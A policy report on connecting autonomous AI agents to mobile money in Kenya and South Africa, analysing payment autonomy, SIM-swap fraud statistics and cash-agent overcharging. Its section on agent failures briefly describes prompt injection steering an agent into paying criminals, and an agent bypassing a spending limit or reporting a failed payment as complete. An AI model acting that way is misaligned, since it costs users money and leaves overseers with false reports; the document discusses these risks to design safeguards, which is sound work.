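# Deploying autonomous AI agents where regulators and fraud response are weak: lessons from mobile money

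## Mobile money, AI agents and the safeguards around them

Mobile money is an account with a phone company or its affiliate that is tied to a phone number and doesn't require a bank account. The best-known service is M-Pesa, which Kenya's largest phone company, Safaricom, launched in March 2007. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, people use these accounts the way people elsewhere use current accounts and payment cards. AI agents, which are much newer, are software built on language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). They plan steps and use tools to carry out actions, such as making a payment, with limited human approval. Phone companies, card networks and independent developers are starting to connect AI agents to mobile money.

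In many of the countries concerned, few fraud victims recover their money and regulators have little capacity to test software. Nobody has yet observed AI agents failing there on a large scale, so the evidence has to come from mobile money, mostly in Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria, Ghana and Uganda, and from tests and incidents involving AI agents in other settings. Mobile money is a reasonable precedent because it also reached millions of people before most of the rules for it existed. *How to Make Mobile Money and Digital Financial Services Work for Consumers*, by Sommer, Nsengumuremyi and colleagues, describes a "wait-and-see" strategy in Kenya, and a similar pattern in Uganda, under which the market grew fast and consumer protection came late. Nigeria instead restricted mobile money to licensed banks, which by the paper's account held back early growth.

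The Kenyan numbers are large. Over 86% of adults use mobile money, according to the 2024 household survey that Sommer and colleagues cite, and M-Pesa had 92.3% of the market that year. Sakwa (2026), in *M-Pesa, Airtel Money Hit Over 600K Mobile Money Agents in Kenya*, reports 53.4 million subscriptions and 602,470 cash agents, the shopkeepers and kiosks that swap cash for mobile money on commission. (The subscriptions come to slightly more than one per inhabitant, but some people hold several and others none.)

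### One M-Pesa payment, step by step

To open an account, a customer visits a cash agent and shows an identity document, usually a national ID card. The account is linked to her SIM card, and she chooses a secret PIN. To deposit money, she hands cash to the cash agent, who transfers the same amount to her from his own electronic balance, called his float.

Suppose she then sends 1,000 shillings to her brother in another town. She dials a short service code, which opens a text menu over the phone network, so she needs only a basic phone and no internet connection. On a smartphone, she can use Safaricom's app instead. She picks "send money", types his phone number and the amount, and enters her PIN. Safaricom's computers check the PIN and her balance, then make the payment by updating the ledger, taking 1,000 shillings plus any fee off her account and adding 1,000 to his. Both of them get a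 text message with a reference code and the amount. To pay a shop or a utility, she would follow the same steps but enter the business's Till or PayBill number, a short number for receiving M-Pesa payments, instead of a phone number.

To withdraw the money in cash, her brother visits a cash agent and enters the cash agent's number, the amount and his PIN. The ledger moves that amount from his account to the cash agent's float. The cash agent sees the confirmation and counts out the notes.

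Anything that went wrong earlier is harder to undo after cash-out. While the 1,000 shillings sit in an account, Safaricom can in principle reverse the entry. Once somebody has withdrawn the cash, getting the money back means finding that person. Cashing out is easy in Kenya, which already had 228 active cash agents per 100,000 adults in 2019, 20 times the number of bank branches according to Sommer and colleagues. Customers withdrew 8.3 trillion shillings through cash agents in 2025, by Sakwa's reading of central bank data.

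Her phone number is both the account number people use to pay her and the way Safaricom recognises her. A cash agent looked at her ID card once, at registration. Since then, the company has assumed that any instruction sent from her SIM card with the right PIN comes from her. One-time codes, which companies text to a phone to check that the user controls the number, rely on the same assumption. A criminal who moves her number to his own SIM card, as in SIM-swap fraud, therefore gains much of what companies use to identify her.

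Safaricom has tightened this arrangement slightly. Its new app completes a transaction only when an active SIM card is physically in the phone, according to Capital FM's *Safaricom to Introduce AI Features in My OneApp for Automated Payments* (2026). That should stop a thief working remotely with a customer's login details, but it probably does less against one who has already moved her number to a SIM card in his own phone. A PIN also doesn't prove that the customer understood what she was approving, because in authorised payment fraud a criminal deceives her into entering the correct PIN herself.

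### How much an AI agent may do alone

In mobile money, "agent" already means a cash agent, who has little in common with an AI agent. *Agentic commerce rises but trust remains key* (Mzekandaba, 2026) defines agentic commerce as purchases that an AI agent initiates, negotiates or completes for a user or business, often with minimal human involvement. That definition covers very different arrangements, so it helps to separate four degrees of autonomy.

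| Degree of autonomy | What the software does | What releases the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filling in details | Enters the payee and amount for a payment the customer has already decided to make | The customer's PIN or fingerprint |
| Proposing a payment | Works out that something needs paying and puts it in front of the customer | The customer's PIN or fingerprint |
| Paying after approval | Sends the payment itself once a person has agreed to that payee and amount | A "yes" in an app or chat window, then the software's own credentials |
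| Paying under standing permission | Pays whenever the customer's earlier rules allow it | The earlier permission |

The most important distinction is between software that proposes a payment and software that makes the payment after a person approves it. If the software only fills in or proposes a payment, the customer still enters their own PIN to send the money, so any protection the PIN gives remains. Once software can make payments itself, it holds credentials that can move money. Any human check then happens in a different program, and the payment company may be unable to tell whether it happened.

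### Products in Kenya

Safaricom's AI Pay is at the bottom of this scale and is not really an AI agent, since it plans nothing and cannot make a payment itself. According to Ngugi (2026), in *Safaricom AI Pay Lets M-PESA Users Scan Receipts to Pay*, customers could use it by October 2026 in My OneApp, the app that combines M-Pesa with Safaricom's other services. The customer scans a printed or handwritten receipt, the software fills in the Till or PayBill number and the amount, and the customer confirms with a PIN or fingerprint. Safaricom introduced QR-code and tap-to-pay options at about the same time. Bwire (2026), in *Safaricom’s New M-PESA Scan-to-Pay, Tap-to-Pay and AI Pay*, explains that those options get the payment details from the merchant's own code or terminal, while AI Pay relies on the software reading the receipt correctly. Ngugi expects fewer wrong digits than with typing,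 which is plausible for printed receipts but less obvious for handwritten ones.

Safaricom's managers want to go much further. At a company event in Nairobi in April 2026, Peter Gichangi, who leads the app, described a future "agentic" version. On the first of the month it would tell the user that "you have rent to pay and it is paying it for you". It would also choose the cheaper taxi and order breakfast wherever the loyalty points were best, the business news site Khusoko reported. His description includes no PIN step, so the app would be paying under standing permission. In June, Gichangi told Capital FM about more modest plans for the nearer term. The app would suggest nearby merchants and send reminders about recurring utility bills, which would propose a payment without making it.

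This would reach several million people, but the evidence does not allow a much more precise estimate. Khusoko reports 6.5 million monthly users in April, Capital FM reports 4.7 million registered users in June, and Ngugi reports 7 million downloads by October. Monthly users should not outnumber registered users, so at least one of these figures must count something different.

M-Pesa customers can already pay rent automatically without AI. Safaricom lists rent as a use for *M-PESA Ratiba*, a standing-order service that works on any handset. Under Safaricom's instructions, the customer enters the payee, an amount of up to 250,000 shillings, the first and last dates, the frequency, and then her PIN. She can delete the order later but cannot modify it. The payments then go out automatically, whereas the service's reminders require her to make each payment by hand (TechArena, 2024). M-Pesa has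 therefore offered standing permission for some time, but the customer fixes in advance nearly everything that a fraudster would want to change. An AI agent would decide some of those things for her, which makes it attractive but also creates the new risk.

Stella Muraguri, a Kenyan lawyer on a panel at the April event, argued that an instruction to pay "all my electricity bill" is too loose. She said consent should cover how much to pay and to which account, so that the user is not responsible if the software pays some random number. Henry Thuku of the card network Visa wanted an agent with authority for certain transactions to be able to make only those. Both were describing scoped authority, which limits an AI agent's permission to stated payees, amounts, purposes and times.

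Independent developers are already connecting AI agents to M-Pesa without waiting for Safaricom. *mpesa-mcp*, listed in Glama's online directory of connectors between language models and outside services, is a set of M-Pesa tools by the developer Gabriel Mahia. One tool lets an AI agent ask Safaricom's system to send a payment prompt to any customer's phone. The customer can then enter her PIN, cancel or let the prompt expire. Another tool lets the agent set up a Ratiba standing order, which the customer must also approve by PIN, so even a very capable model cannot complete either step without her.

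The same connector also describes eight tools that send money or airtime, mostly from a business's own account, without needing the customer's PIN. Mahia warns that "a language model can be talked into paying anyone any amount," so the defaults cap each payment at 20,000 shillings and each session at 50,000, and the operator can add a list of permitted payees. Before each payment, a prompt asks the operator to approve the exact recipient and amount, and the approval lapses after five minutes. But the operator can switch this step off, which in effect gives the agent standing permission to pay within the caps and any payee list. The session budget also resets whenever the server restarts. All of this is the developer's own description, with no independent audit or usage figures. Glama's inspection of the connector found only five tools, and the airtime tool was the only one of the eight among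 them.

Connectors like this one use M-Pesa's application programming interfaces, through which one program sends requests to another. In November 2025 a Safaricom executive, Esther Waititu, said that 25% of all M-Pesa transactions now run through these interfaces. *Safaricom unveils Daraja 3.0 as M-PESA API transactions surge* (Kanali, 2025) adds that the platform serves over 105,000 outside developers and 66,000 integrations, and that new interfaces let connected devices start payments on their own. The 25% includes transactions from the systems of banks, retailers and financial start-ups, so it does not measure AI use, and the customer presumably still types a PIN in many of those payments. It does suggest that AI agents can begin using M-Pesa without a public launch, since a request generated by a model may look to Safaricom like one from any other business program.

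### South Africa, and how early all this is

In South Africa, current preparations for payments by AI agents use bank cards. In May 2026 Visa (2026) announced Agentic Ready, a programme in which card-issuing banks test payments that AI agents initiate. The South African banks Discovery Bank and First National Bank were among the early participants. In June Mazodze (2026) reported in *Visa lays groundwork for AI payments in South Africa* that Visa was enrolling local banks for autonomous payments. None had gone live in the country when van Rooyen's *Visa prepares South African banks for AI agent-powered autonomous transactions* appeared later that month. The design Thuku describes has no M-Pesa-style PIN. The agent would pay with a token that stands in for the card details. The system issues the token to a specific user and limits it to a defined use.

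South African shoppers seem wary of letting AI agents make purchases. Mzekandaba reports a survey in which 77% had used AI tools for shopping tasks, but only 23% would trust an AI agent to complete the checkout. Visa commissioned the survey, which covered 5,800 adults in 17 countries, or about 340 per country if the sample was even. Survey answers about a product people have never used are also fairly weak evidence of what they will do once it is in their banking app.

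Richer countries are not far ahead. The first British purchase that an AI agent made by direct bank payment was nine small pizzas, bought in a trial inside the financial regulator's test environment, according to Guardian reporting summarised by Neely (2026) in *The first agent payment was a pizza*. The agent belonged to the pizza chain, so it was working for the seller. Uber told investors that in one week AI agents from other companies placed four ride bookings and about 500 food orders, out of roughly 320 million in total. In Singapore, the bill-payment company AXS plans to let AI agents pay more than 800 billers within limits that customers set, according to Chee (2026) in *AXS, Visa and Mastercard partner to let AI agents pay bills*. That would probably be standing permission, depending on how often customers have to confirm. Nobody has run such systems for several years, so Kenyan and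 South African regulators have no long record from elsewhere to consult.

### Three safeguards and three quantities

When a payment by an AI agent goes wrong, three safeguards largely determine who bears the loss and how big it gets.

Recourse is the practical means of reporting a loss, having it investigated and getting money back. Some American banks are already narrowing it for customers who use AI agents. Neely notes that under Citi's new terms, customers who give an outside agent access to their account bear the losses even if someone hacks them. Wells Fargo holds customers liable for everything their agent does until they tell the bank they have revoked its access.

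Identity infrastructure means the registers, SIM records and checks that tie an account or an instruction to a particular person. AI agents complicate this, because a payment company now needs to know which software sent an instruction and whether the customer authorised it. The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026) describes a joint "Know-Your-Agent" framework meant to help card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted agents. Such standards identify the software, but they still rely on somebody having identified the customer correctly, which in Kenya depends on the SIM card and the ID check at the cash agent's counter.

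Oversight is the ability of regulators to see how a product performs, to require changes and to stop it.

Three quantities show whether the safeguards are working: how often payments go wrong; the time to stop, which runs from the first loss that a fault or fraud causes to the moment somebody halts it; and the recovery share, the fraction of lost money that victims get back. They combine roughly like this:

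loss left with customers = payments per day × share that go wrong × average amount × days to stop × (1 − recovery share)

An invented example shows how much the last two terms matter. Suppose a service makes a million payments a day, averaging 1,000 shillings, and one in 10,000 goes wrong. Customers lose 100,000 shillings a day. If the company stops the fault in two days and victims recover 80%, customers are left 40,000 shillings short. If it takes 30 days and they recover 10%, they are short by 2.7 million, nearly 70 times as much, with the same software. So an error rate from a laboratory, or from a country with good fraud response, is by itself a poor guide to the harm to expect in Kenya or Uganda. The formula also understates the harm from slow responses, because it treats the daily loss as constant, whereas criminals who find a weakness tend to use it more. Slow responses also reduce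 recovery, because the longer a fraud runs, the more of the money has already left through a cash agent.

### Four ways for an AI agent to fail

The agent may make a mistake without any criminal involved, such as reading a 7 as a 1 on a handwritten receipt or paying the same invoice twice. The accidental payee is often a registered business, and a reversal fixes the mistake if someone notices in time. But software repeats its errors. A model that misreads a common receipt layout can misdirect the payments of everyone who uses it until the developer fixes it, whereas a person who mistypes a Till number loses only one payment.

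A criminal may deceive the agent with a false invoice, a copy of a real shop's website, or prompt injection, in which the agent reads planted text and treats it as an instruction. The agent then pays the criminal while acting within its permissions. On the ledger, the payment looks the same as one the customer wanted, as it does when a swindler fools a human payer. Better identification of the agent does not help much, because the right agent, acting for the right customer, did send the instruction. Limits on payees and amounts help more.

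An attacker may take over an agent by stealing the password, key or phone number through which it receives orders. The boundary between takeover and deception is blurry, since one planted instruction can misdirect an agent for a long time. A workable test is whether the attacker needs a credential or only has to get some text in front of the agent. In a takeover, the owner can shut the attacker out by cancelling the stolen credential, provided she finds out and can reach someone who will act on her call.

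Finally, the agent may do something its user would not have allowed, even if nobody has tampered with it and it has not misread anything. It might get round a spending limit to finish a task, or report a failed payment as complete. The user may have only the agent's account as evidence of what happened. Mahia's connector keeps its own record of what it authorised, so the operator does not have to rely on the model's account. An ordinary M-Pesa customer gets a confirmation text directly from Safaricom. This protects her as long as she reads her messages herself and does not leave that to the agent.

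## SIM-swap fraud in case files and official counts

When a customer loses a phone or damages a SIM card, the phone company can deactivate the old card and move the number to a new one. Safaricom did this about 28,000 times a day in 2024, according to *Safaricom cuts SIM swap fraud to 40 in every 750,000 swaps* (Lawi, 2024). In SIM-swap fraud, a criminal gets the new card and receives the victim's calls and texts. Some Kenyan statistics about this fraud are widely quoted, and the most dramatic one almost certainly combines two unrelated cases.

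### How the fraud works and who can stop it

| Stage | What the criminal does | Who can interrupt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering data | Collects the victim's name, ID number and phone number from leaked records, social media or a call in which he poses as customer care | The victim, or whoever holds the records |
| Getting the swap | Shows a forged ID, deceives a customer service worker or bribes an insider | The phone company, by checking identity properly or contacting the old SIM first |
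| Taking over accounts | Receives one-time codes and resets PINs and passwords | The bank or mobile money company, if it knows the number has just moved |
| Emptying them | Sends the balance elsewhere and borrows on any overdraft | The same company, by holding unusual transfers |
| Cashing out | Withdraws the money through cash agents | The company holding the receiving account, if it hears in time |

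Moving the number does not reveal the victim's M-Pesa PIN. The criminal must already have it, perhaps from an earlier phone call, or must reset it using her personal details. A bank that relies on texted one-time codes may be easier to get into, since those codes now go straight to him. (So would the codes protecting an AI agent that takes orders from her number.)

The victim's first warning is usually that her phone loses service. She may mistake this for a network fault, and she can't use that line to call for help. *Sim card swap* (Indeje, 2022), a post to a Kenyan technology mailing list, describes a case in which criminals took 2.6 million shillings within hours.

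Institutions can be much slower than that. In its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), the international police organisation INTERPOL describes banks that could detect suspicious transactions but lacked the authority or technical means to block swaps or freeze accounts without a court order, which often took weeks to months to get. INTERPOL adds that phone companies often refuse to share their SIM-swap logs without a court order. The report generalises about the continent and gives no separate timings for Kenya or South Africa. But even a one-day delay would have been too long in the 2022 case, so a bank probably needs an automatic signal from the phone company to do much against this kind of fraud.

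A subscriber replying to Indeje recommended dialling a Safaricom code in advance to stop cash agents from replacing the SIM card. After that, only a Safaricom shop can replace the card, and the customer must appear in person with her original ID. This should help against a careless or dishonest cash agent, but the customer still depends on the shop's own check.

### Arrests and a court ruling in Kenya

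Some criminals attempt SIM swaps in person at operators' shops. Commsrisk's *Notorious Mobile Money SIM Swap Fraudster Arrested in the Act* reports that detectives arrested a man at a Safaricom shop in Thika, near Nairobi, after he presented a forged ID card and a fake police letter. He was impersonating the intended victim, whom investigators believe he chose for the size of the M-Pesa balance. *Sim Swap Fraudster Nabbed in Safaricom Shop Sting Operation* (Kombo, September 2023) appears to describe the same arrest. Because the police were waiting for him, the case doesn't show whether the shop's staff would have caught him on their own.

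Other police files describe fraud on a larger scale. Techweez (2018) reported that by August 2018 investigators had arrested 22 people over SIM swaps, including Safaricom employees and university students, and had found 30,000 SIM cards in the latest raid alone. Much of the attention then was on Mulot, a farming town in western Kenya. Seven years later, Olage (2025) reported in *Mulot SIM-Swap Fraudsters Relocate Operations from Bomet and Narok to Major Cities* that police described a network that had scattered to larger towns and adopted more sophisticated methods. The crackdown evidently disrupted the gangs in Mulot. It is much less clear whether it reduced fraud in Kenya as a whole, because cases in Mulot would also fall if the offenders moved elsewhere.

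Arrests continued in 2026. In June, police linked a suspect to the theft of more than 450,000 shillings from one victim, according to Techpoint Africa's *Kenyans lose KSh 491 million to SIM hijack scams*. In July, police arrested eight people over an alleged fraud of 1.2 million shillings. These are accusations, and the amounts are what investigators gave at the time of arrest.

A civil ruling may matter more for victims. In June 2026 Kenya's High Court held Safaricom and Diamond Trust Bank jointly responsible for a customer's loss of 4.4 million shillings after fraudsters took over her number, Techpoint Africa reports. The court found that the phone company and the bank each had a duty to guard against foreseeable SIM-swap fraud. The report is an AI-assisted news digest that gets another figure in the same item wrong, so its account needs checking against the judgment. If the summary is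 right, a victim can claim against the company that moved her number even when the money was taken from a bank. She would still have to go to court, which makes little sense for a loss of 5,000 shillings.

### The 327% rise

In October 2025, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025) reported that Safaricom's investigations into SIM-swap fraud had risen from 11 to 47 cases, an increase of 327%. It is easy to misunderstand what a "case" is in these figures.

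The fraud investigations that Safaricom reports are very probably investigations of its own staff. *Safaricom fires 24 employees for M-Pesa fraud* (Ngugi, 2022) reports that the company conducted 27 fraud investigations in the year to March 2022, ten of them into SIM swaps, and that the 27 ended in 24 dismissals and three warnings. Safaricom can only dismiss people who work for it, so a count in which every case ends in a dismissal or a warning must be a count of employees, or of incidents involving them. People Daily's *Safaricom fires 113 staff amid strengthened governance and ethics measures* reports that 113 investigations led to 113 dismissals in the year to March 2025. Safaricom's *2023 Sustainable Business Report* (2023) also lists the types of case alongside dismissals and warnings, under anti-corruption.

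The 47 cases do not show how many victims there were. One corrupt employee could have moved dozens of phone numbers, and a swap in which a stranger fooled an honest employee might not appear at all.

The earlier counts were also small: 6, 4 and 10 SIM-swap cases in the years to March 2020, 2021 and 2022, according to Safaricom's *2022 Sustainable Business Report* (2022). Compared with these, 47 looks like a real increase, but it could reflect a change in detection or even labelling rather than more fraud. According to allAfrica, SIM-swap investigations rose from 11 to 47 while investigations into procedural breaches involving unauthorised access fell from 92 to 57. The combined total went from 103 to 104. An employee who carries out a fraudulent swap has usually also breached procedure, so Safaricom may have started filing similar misconduct under a different name. I'm not very confident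 in this explanation, but a fourfold increase in crime is hard to reconcile with a nearly constant total.

Safaricom's reporting year ends in March, so "2025" here almost certainly means April 2024 to March 2025, and nine of those twelve months fell in 2024. For the following year, *Safaricom Dismissed 118 Employees in Fraud Cases* (Wakoba, 2026) reports 118 fraud investigations and 118 dismissals but gives no separate figure for SIM swaps.

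Safaricom has published a more useful number, the share of swaps that are fraudulent. Lawi reported that in November 2024 the company put this at 40 in every 750,000, or about one in 19,000. At 28,000 swaps a day, that is roughly 545 fraudulent swaps a year, more than ten times the 47 investigations. Even this is probably too low, since Safaricom can only count the frauds it recognises and has an interest in reporting a small number.

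Mwanaspoti's *How Kenyans lost Sh491m, cryptos via SIM hijack* reports that the company has since said fraudulent swaps fell by 65% after it introduced a platform that runs automated checks before each replacement. The figure is hard to use without a starting number or dates. But fraudulent swaps could fall while investigations of staff rise, particularly if the company is looking harder.

### The 123,000 SIM cards

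The other famous number, more than 500 million shillings, comes from a different kind of fraud. In February 2023 police arrested eight men whom they accused of taking that amount from Fuliza, Safaricom's overdraft service, which lets M-Pesa customers complete a payment when their balance is too low. Mwende (2023) reported in *8 suspects arrested for allegedly swindling Fuliza Sh500 million* that, according to detectives, the suspects had registered SIM cards with fraudulently generated ID numbers and then borrowed on them. The police found thousands of Safaricom and Airtel SIM cards.

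Borrowers joined Fuliza with over 123,000 new phone numbers in January 2022 and took loans, according to police data in NTV Kenya's *Eight suspects arrested in KES 500 million Fuliza fraud scheme*. They then abandoned the numbers or switched them off. ITWeb Africa (2023) reports the same figure for the period "since January 2022", which could be much longer. Citizen Digital's *Revealed* likewise dates the thefts to 2022 and 2023.

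The suspects allegedly opened new lines under other people's identities, using information from the National Registration Bureau, the government office that holds Kenyans' identity records, so they did not need to take over anyone's existing number. According to the police account in ITWeb Africa, the money belonged to Safaricom, not to customers with M-Pesa balances. The people whose identities the gang used may still have been harmed in a different way, for instance if a lender pursued them for the debt.

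Checks on SIM replacement would not have stopped this scheme. Better checks at registration might have, although a criminal with access to the official register can supply details that match it. A lower borrowing limit for new numbers would have reduced the loss. The fund's managers noticed an unusual spike in borrowing, but a report reached the banking fraud police only in August 2022, seven months after the January loans, and the arrests came six months after that.

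### How the two cases became one statistic

In June 2026 INTERPOL wrote that SIM-swap fraud in Kenya had "surged by 327 per cent" in 2025, with more than 123,000 fraudulent SIMs issued and an estimated $3.8 million drained from mobile wallets. The footnote cites only a Capital FM story headlined "Safaricom SIM swap fraud investigations up 327pc". The allAfrica story with the same headline reports a rise from 11 to 47 investigations, but it doesn't mention 123,000 SIM cards or give a figure for losses.

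The 123,000 figure matches the Fuliza case, and the amount of money nearly matches too. At the exchange rate Mwanaspoti uses, 500 million shillings is about $3.9 million. In November 2025, ScamWatchHQ (2025) had already listed the 327% rise and the 123,000 SIM cards next to each other in an article on M-Pesa fraud. ScamWatchHQ is generally a weak source, and there is no evidence that INTERPOL's staff used it, but its article presented the two cases separately and shows how easily a reader could have combined them.

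The combined claim is also implausible. At Safaricom's 2024 volume, 123,000 fraudulent swaps in a year would be about 1.2% of all replacements, over 200 times the rate the company reports. Safaricom may well undercount, but probably not by that much. The loss per SIM card would be only about 4,000 shillings, whereas the individual SIM-swap cases above involved hundreds of thousands or millions. That is little to gain from forging an ID and visiting a shop, but it is a plausible overdraft on a new account.

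INTERPOL therefore very likely merged two separate matters. The 327% is the growth in one company's internal investigations, mostly during 2024, and the 123,000 is the number of new lines in an alleged loan fraud that began in 2022. Neither is a count of Kenyans who lost their phone numbers in 2025. The report carries a notice that it had not been formally edited, but it also describes its open-source material as cross-checked against police cases.

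Newspapers then made the claim more specific. Mwanaspoti's *Kenya in focus as East Africa flagged over mobile cash fraud* said that the 123,000 cards let criminals hijack victims' numbers. It also added unspecified cryptocurrency to the $3.8 million, while Techpoint Africa reported the whole amount as cryptocurrency. Police had attributed the loss to Safaricom's overdraft service in 2023, three years before it was reported as a theft from crypto investors.

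### South Africa

Since 2009, South Africa has required phone companies to register SIM cards against a customer's name, ID number and address under an interception law, RICA. Registration makes anonymous numbers harder to get, but it does less to prevent SIM swaps, because the criminal impersonates someone who is already properly registered. The register helps only if someone checks the person requesting the new SIM against it, using something harder to forge than an ID card.

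The South African Banking Risk Information Centre (SABRIC), which collects fraud figures from banks, reported nearly 98,000 digital banking fraud incidents in 2024, up 86% from the year before, with losses of about 1.9 billion rand. Roughly two-thirds involved banking apps. These totals cover much more than SIM swaps, including cases where criminals tricked customers into giving up their details or approving payments. They can't be converted into a SIM-swap rate or compared with Safaricom's figures.

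An older South African case on liability went the opposite way from the Kenyan ruling. In *Nashua Mobile v GC Pale CC*, reported in 2012, a small business sued its phone company over money that criminals took from its bank account after a fraudulent SIM swap. The High Court in Johannesburg found for the phone company on appeal. One judgment of that age is not a reliable guide to what a court or ombud would decide now, but it illustrates a difficulty for customers, which is that the phone company and the bank can each blame the other, or blame the customer for losing her banking password.

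### Testing the check itself

All of these figures depend on somebody noticing a fraud. Lee, Kaiser, Mayer and colleagues at Princeton University avoided that problem in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020) by attempting swaps themselves. They opened ten prepaid accounts with each of five American phone companies. Research assistants then called customer service, said they had forgotten the PIN, and tried to move each number to a new SIM using only information an attacker could plausibly obtain.

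All ten attempts succeeded at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, and some succeeded at the two smaller companies, Tracfone and US Mobile. A caller who failed one question could often try another. Some questions were also easy to rig. For example, if a company accepted recently dialled numbers as proof of identity, an attacker could leave a missed call so that the victim called back. The researchers also examined more than 140 websites and found 17 where control of the phone number was enough to take over an account.

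With only ten attempts per company, even ten successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. The study also covered only prepaid accounts and telephone requests, and companies have had years to change their procedures. T-Mobile told the researchers that it had stopped using call records in this way. But the problem persists in rich countries. In *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*, Cavaglieri reports that the fraud prevention service Cifas recorded a 38% rise in SIM-swap attacks in Britain in 2025, and blames weak security checks.

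No one seems to have published a similar audit of an African phone company. It would need a different design, with visits to shops and cash agents as well as calls, and permission from the operator or regulator. But fifty test accounts would cost little, and the audit would estimate how often attempted swaps succeed, which can't be worked out from complaints or arrests.

### Which way each count errs

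The number of investigations Safaricom opens is far lower than the number of victims. It may also grow faster than fraud does, because a company opens more cases as it becomes more vigilant. Safaricom's rate of fraudulent swaps is closer to what a customer would want to know, but it is probably also an underestimate.

Police files both understate and overstate SIM-swap fraud. They miss victims who never report, and favour thefts large enough to justify an investigation. But the amounts announced at an arrest can shrink by the time a case reaches court, and the number of SIM cards seized is a poor guide to how many people lost money.

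Unlike Safaricom's investigations, returns from banks overstate SIM-swap fraud, because they include many other frauds. But they understate total phone-related fraud, since they leave out losses from mobile money accounts and anything customers didn't report. Mwanaspoti reports Kenyan mobile banking losses of 810.7 million shillings in 2024, up 344% from the year before. ScamWatchHQ presents the same amount as M-Pesa losses, although mobile banking normally means access to a bank account by phone.

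Press totals can be too high or too low, depending on what they combine. The same coverage also contains a smaller error: INTERPOL found that 97% of the countries answering its survey reported mobile money fraud, but Mwanaspoti reported that 97% identified it as their most common scam. Only 36 of the 49 countries surveyed replied, and the response rate in East Africa was 56%.

The best available estimate for Kenya is several hundred recognised fraudulent swaps a year at Safaricom around 2024, plus an unknown number that went unrecognised. M-Pesa had 35.8 million active customers in the year to March 2025, according to Wakoba, so recognised swaps affect about one customer in 66,000 a year. Even if the true number is ten times higher, a fraudulent swap is rare for any one customer, though ruinous when it happens. Safaricom now names social engineering, which often requires no new SIM card,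 as the main fraud threat to its customers, and in-person deception as the largest part of it.

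## Misconduct by cash agents, staff and connected companies

A criminal attempting a SIM swap usually has to fool or bribe someone who works for the phone company. Cash agents, the company's employees and outside businesses connected to its payment system already have some of the access the criminal wants. The evidence is best for cash agents, because the economist Francis Annan sent trained customers to hundreds of them in rural Ghana and ran experiments on what makes them more honest. There is much less evidence about employees and connected companies.

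### How cash agents are paid, and how some of them cheat

In Ghana the phone company sets the fee, which is normally about 1% of the transaction. *Randomized Entry* (Annan, 2024) reports that the company keeps 60% of the fee and the cash agent gets 40%. On a withdrawal of 100 cedis (about $20 in 2019), the cash agent earns 0.40 cedis. If he charges the customer one extra cedi in cash, he earns 1.40 cedis, three and a half times as much, and nothing unusual appears on the company's ledger.

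The company has little chance of noticing when a cash agent overcharges. Agents record transactions in their own notebooks and usually leave out the fee, according to *Gender and Financial Misconduct* (Annan, 2022). Officially they must all complete training, but only about half of those in Annan's 2019 census had done so, and 37% in a second census in 2021. The company can warn an agent it catches overcharging or withdraw the agent's licence, but it relies mostly on customers to complain, and many of them don't know the correct fee.

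Overcharging is easiest in over-the-counter transactions, where the customer hands over cash and the cash agent sends the money from an account other than the customer's, so she gets no message on her phone to check the fee against. Most of the overcharging Annan found was in these transactions. In others, such as opening an account, his 2019 test customers paid too much only 5% to 8% of the time.

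A cash agent can also split a transaction to earn more commission. The Ghanaian fee was 1% for amounts between 50 and 1,000 cedis, and a flat 10 cedis above that. A customer withdrawing 3,000 cedis at once should pay 10 cedis. If the cash agent enters three withdrawals of 1,000 cedis instead, the customer pays 30 cedis and the cash agent's 40% share rises from 4 cedis to 12. Each of the three fees matches the tariff, so an audit that only compares fees with the tariff could miss the split. Annan didn't measure splitting separately.

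Misuse of PINs and identity documents can cost the victim much more. Many customers need help with the menus, and some tell the cash agent their PIN, which lets an agent who also has the phone empty the account. In a survey of Nigerian city-dwellers, 3% of those who used cash agents admitted sharing a PIN or other account details with one (Blackmon, Mazer and Warren, 2021, *Nigeria Consumer Protection in Digital Finance Survey*). A cash agent who copies an ID card can use it to register another SIM card in the customer's name, the kind of fraud behind the 123,000 new lines in the Fuliza case. Customers may never learn that this has happened, so surveys will understate it.

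### Telling customers the price

*Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2023) tests whether information reduces overcharging. The study covered 130 villages and small towns in Eastern Ghana, far enough apart to count as separate markets. In each one, Annan picked a cash agent at random and included the households nearby, 990 customers in all. He then randomly assigned the markets to four groups.

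| | No complaints number | Complaints number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No price information** | 32 markets | 32 markets |
| **Price information** | 31 markets | 35 markets |

Fieldworkers visited each market three times over two months in late 2019. Depending on the group, they taught customers the official fees for common transactions, gave them a toll-free number for reporting overcharging, or did both. They then told the cash agent exactly what his customers had learned. Fieldworkers also visited the 32 comparison markets, so the visits alone shouldn't explain any difference between the groups.

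To measure overcharging, Annan gave local residents cash to make 12 types of real transaction, following a short script. They recorded the charge out of the cash agent's sight, and he compared it with the tariff. Before the programme, cash agents overcharged on 22% of 663 test transactions. In the follow-up audit, at 33 weeks, the rate was 29% in the comparison markets and about 8% where customers had received any of the information, which is 21 percentage points, or 72%, lower. The typical total fee, including any overcharge, fell from about 1.7% of the transaction to 1.1%.

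The better estimate of the programme's effect is a 21-point reduction in overcharging, because it accounts for the rise in overcharging in the comparison villages over the same period. In the treated villages alone, overcharging fell from about 22% to 8%, a drop of only 14 points. Case reports can show that a cash agent cheated and how he did it, but not how often others do the same or whether a remedy works.

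It is less clear which half of the programme mattered. The complaints number, alone or with the price list, had a larger estimated effect than the price list alone, but the differences were barely distinguishable statistically, which is unsurprising with only about 32 cash agents in each group.

Cash agents outside the programme also became more honest if they worked in the same villages. This effect is 15 points in an earlier draft, Annan (2021), and 21 points in the 2023 draft. The headline result is stable, and it is still 21 points and 72% in the *Journal of Political Economy* article, Annan (2025).

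Customers used mobile money more as it got cheaper. The amount they transacted each week rose by about 46%, and cash agents' mobile money sales rose by 55%. Households were about 7 percentage points less likely to suffer a financial shock they couldn't pay for, though poverty didn't change. Customers' opinion of cash agents improved by 7 points, but the evidence that this was a real change is weak (p = 0.095).

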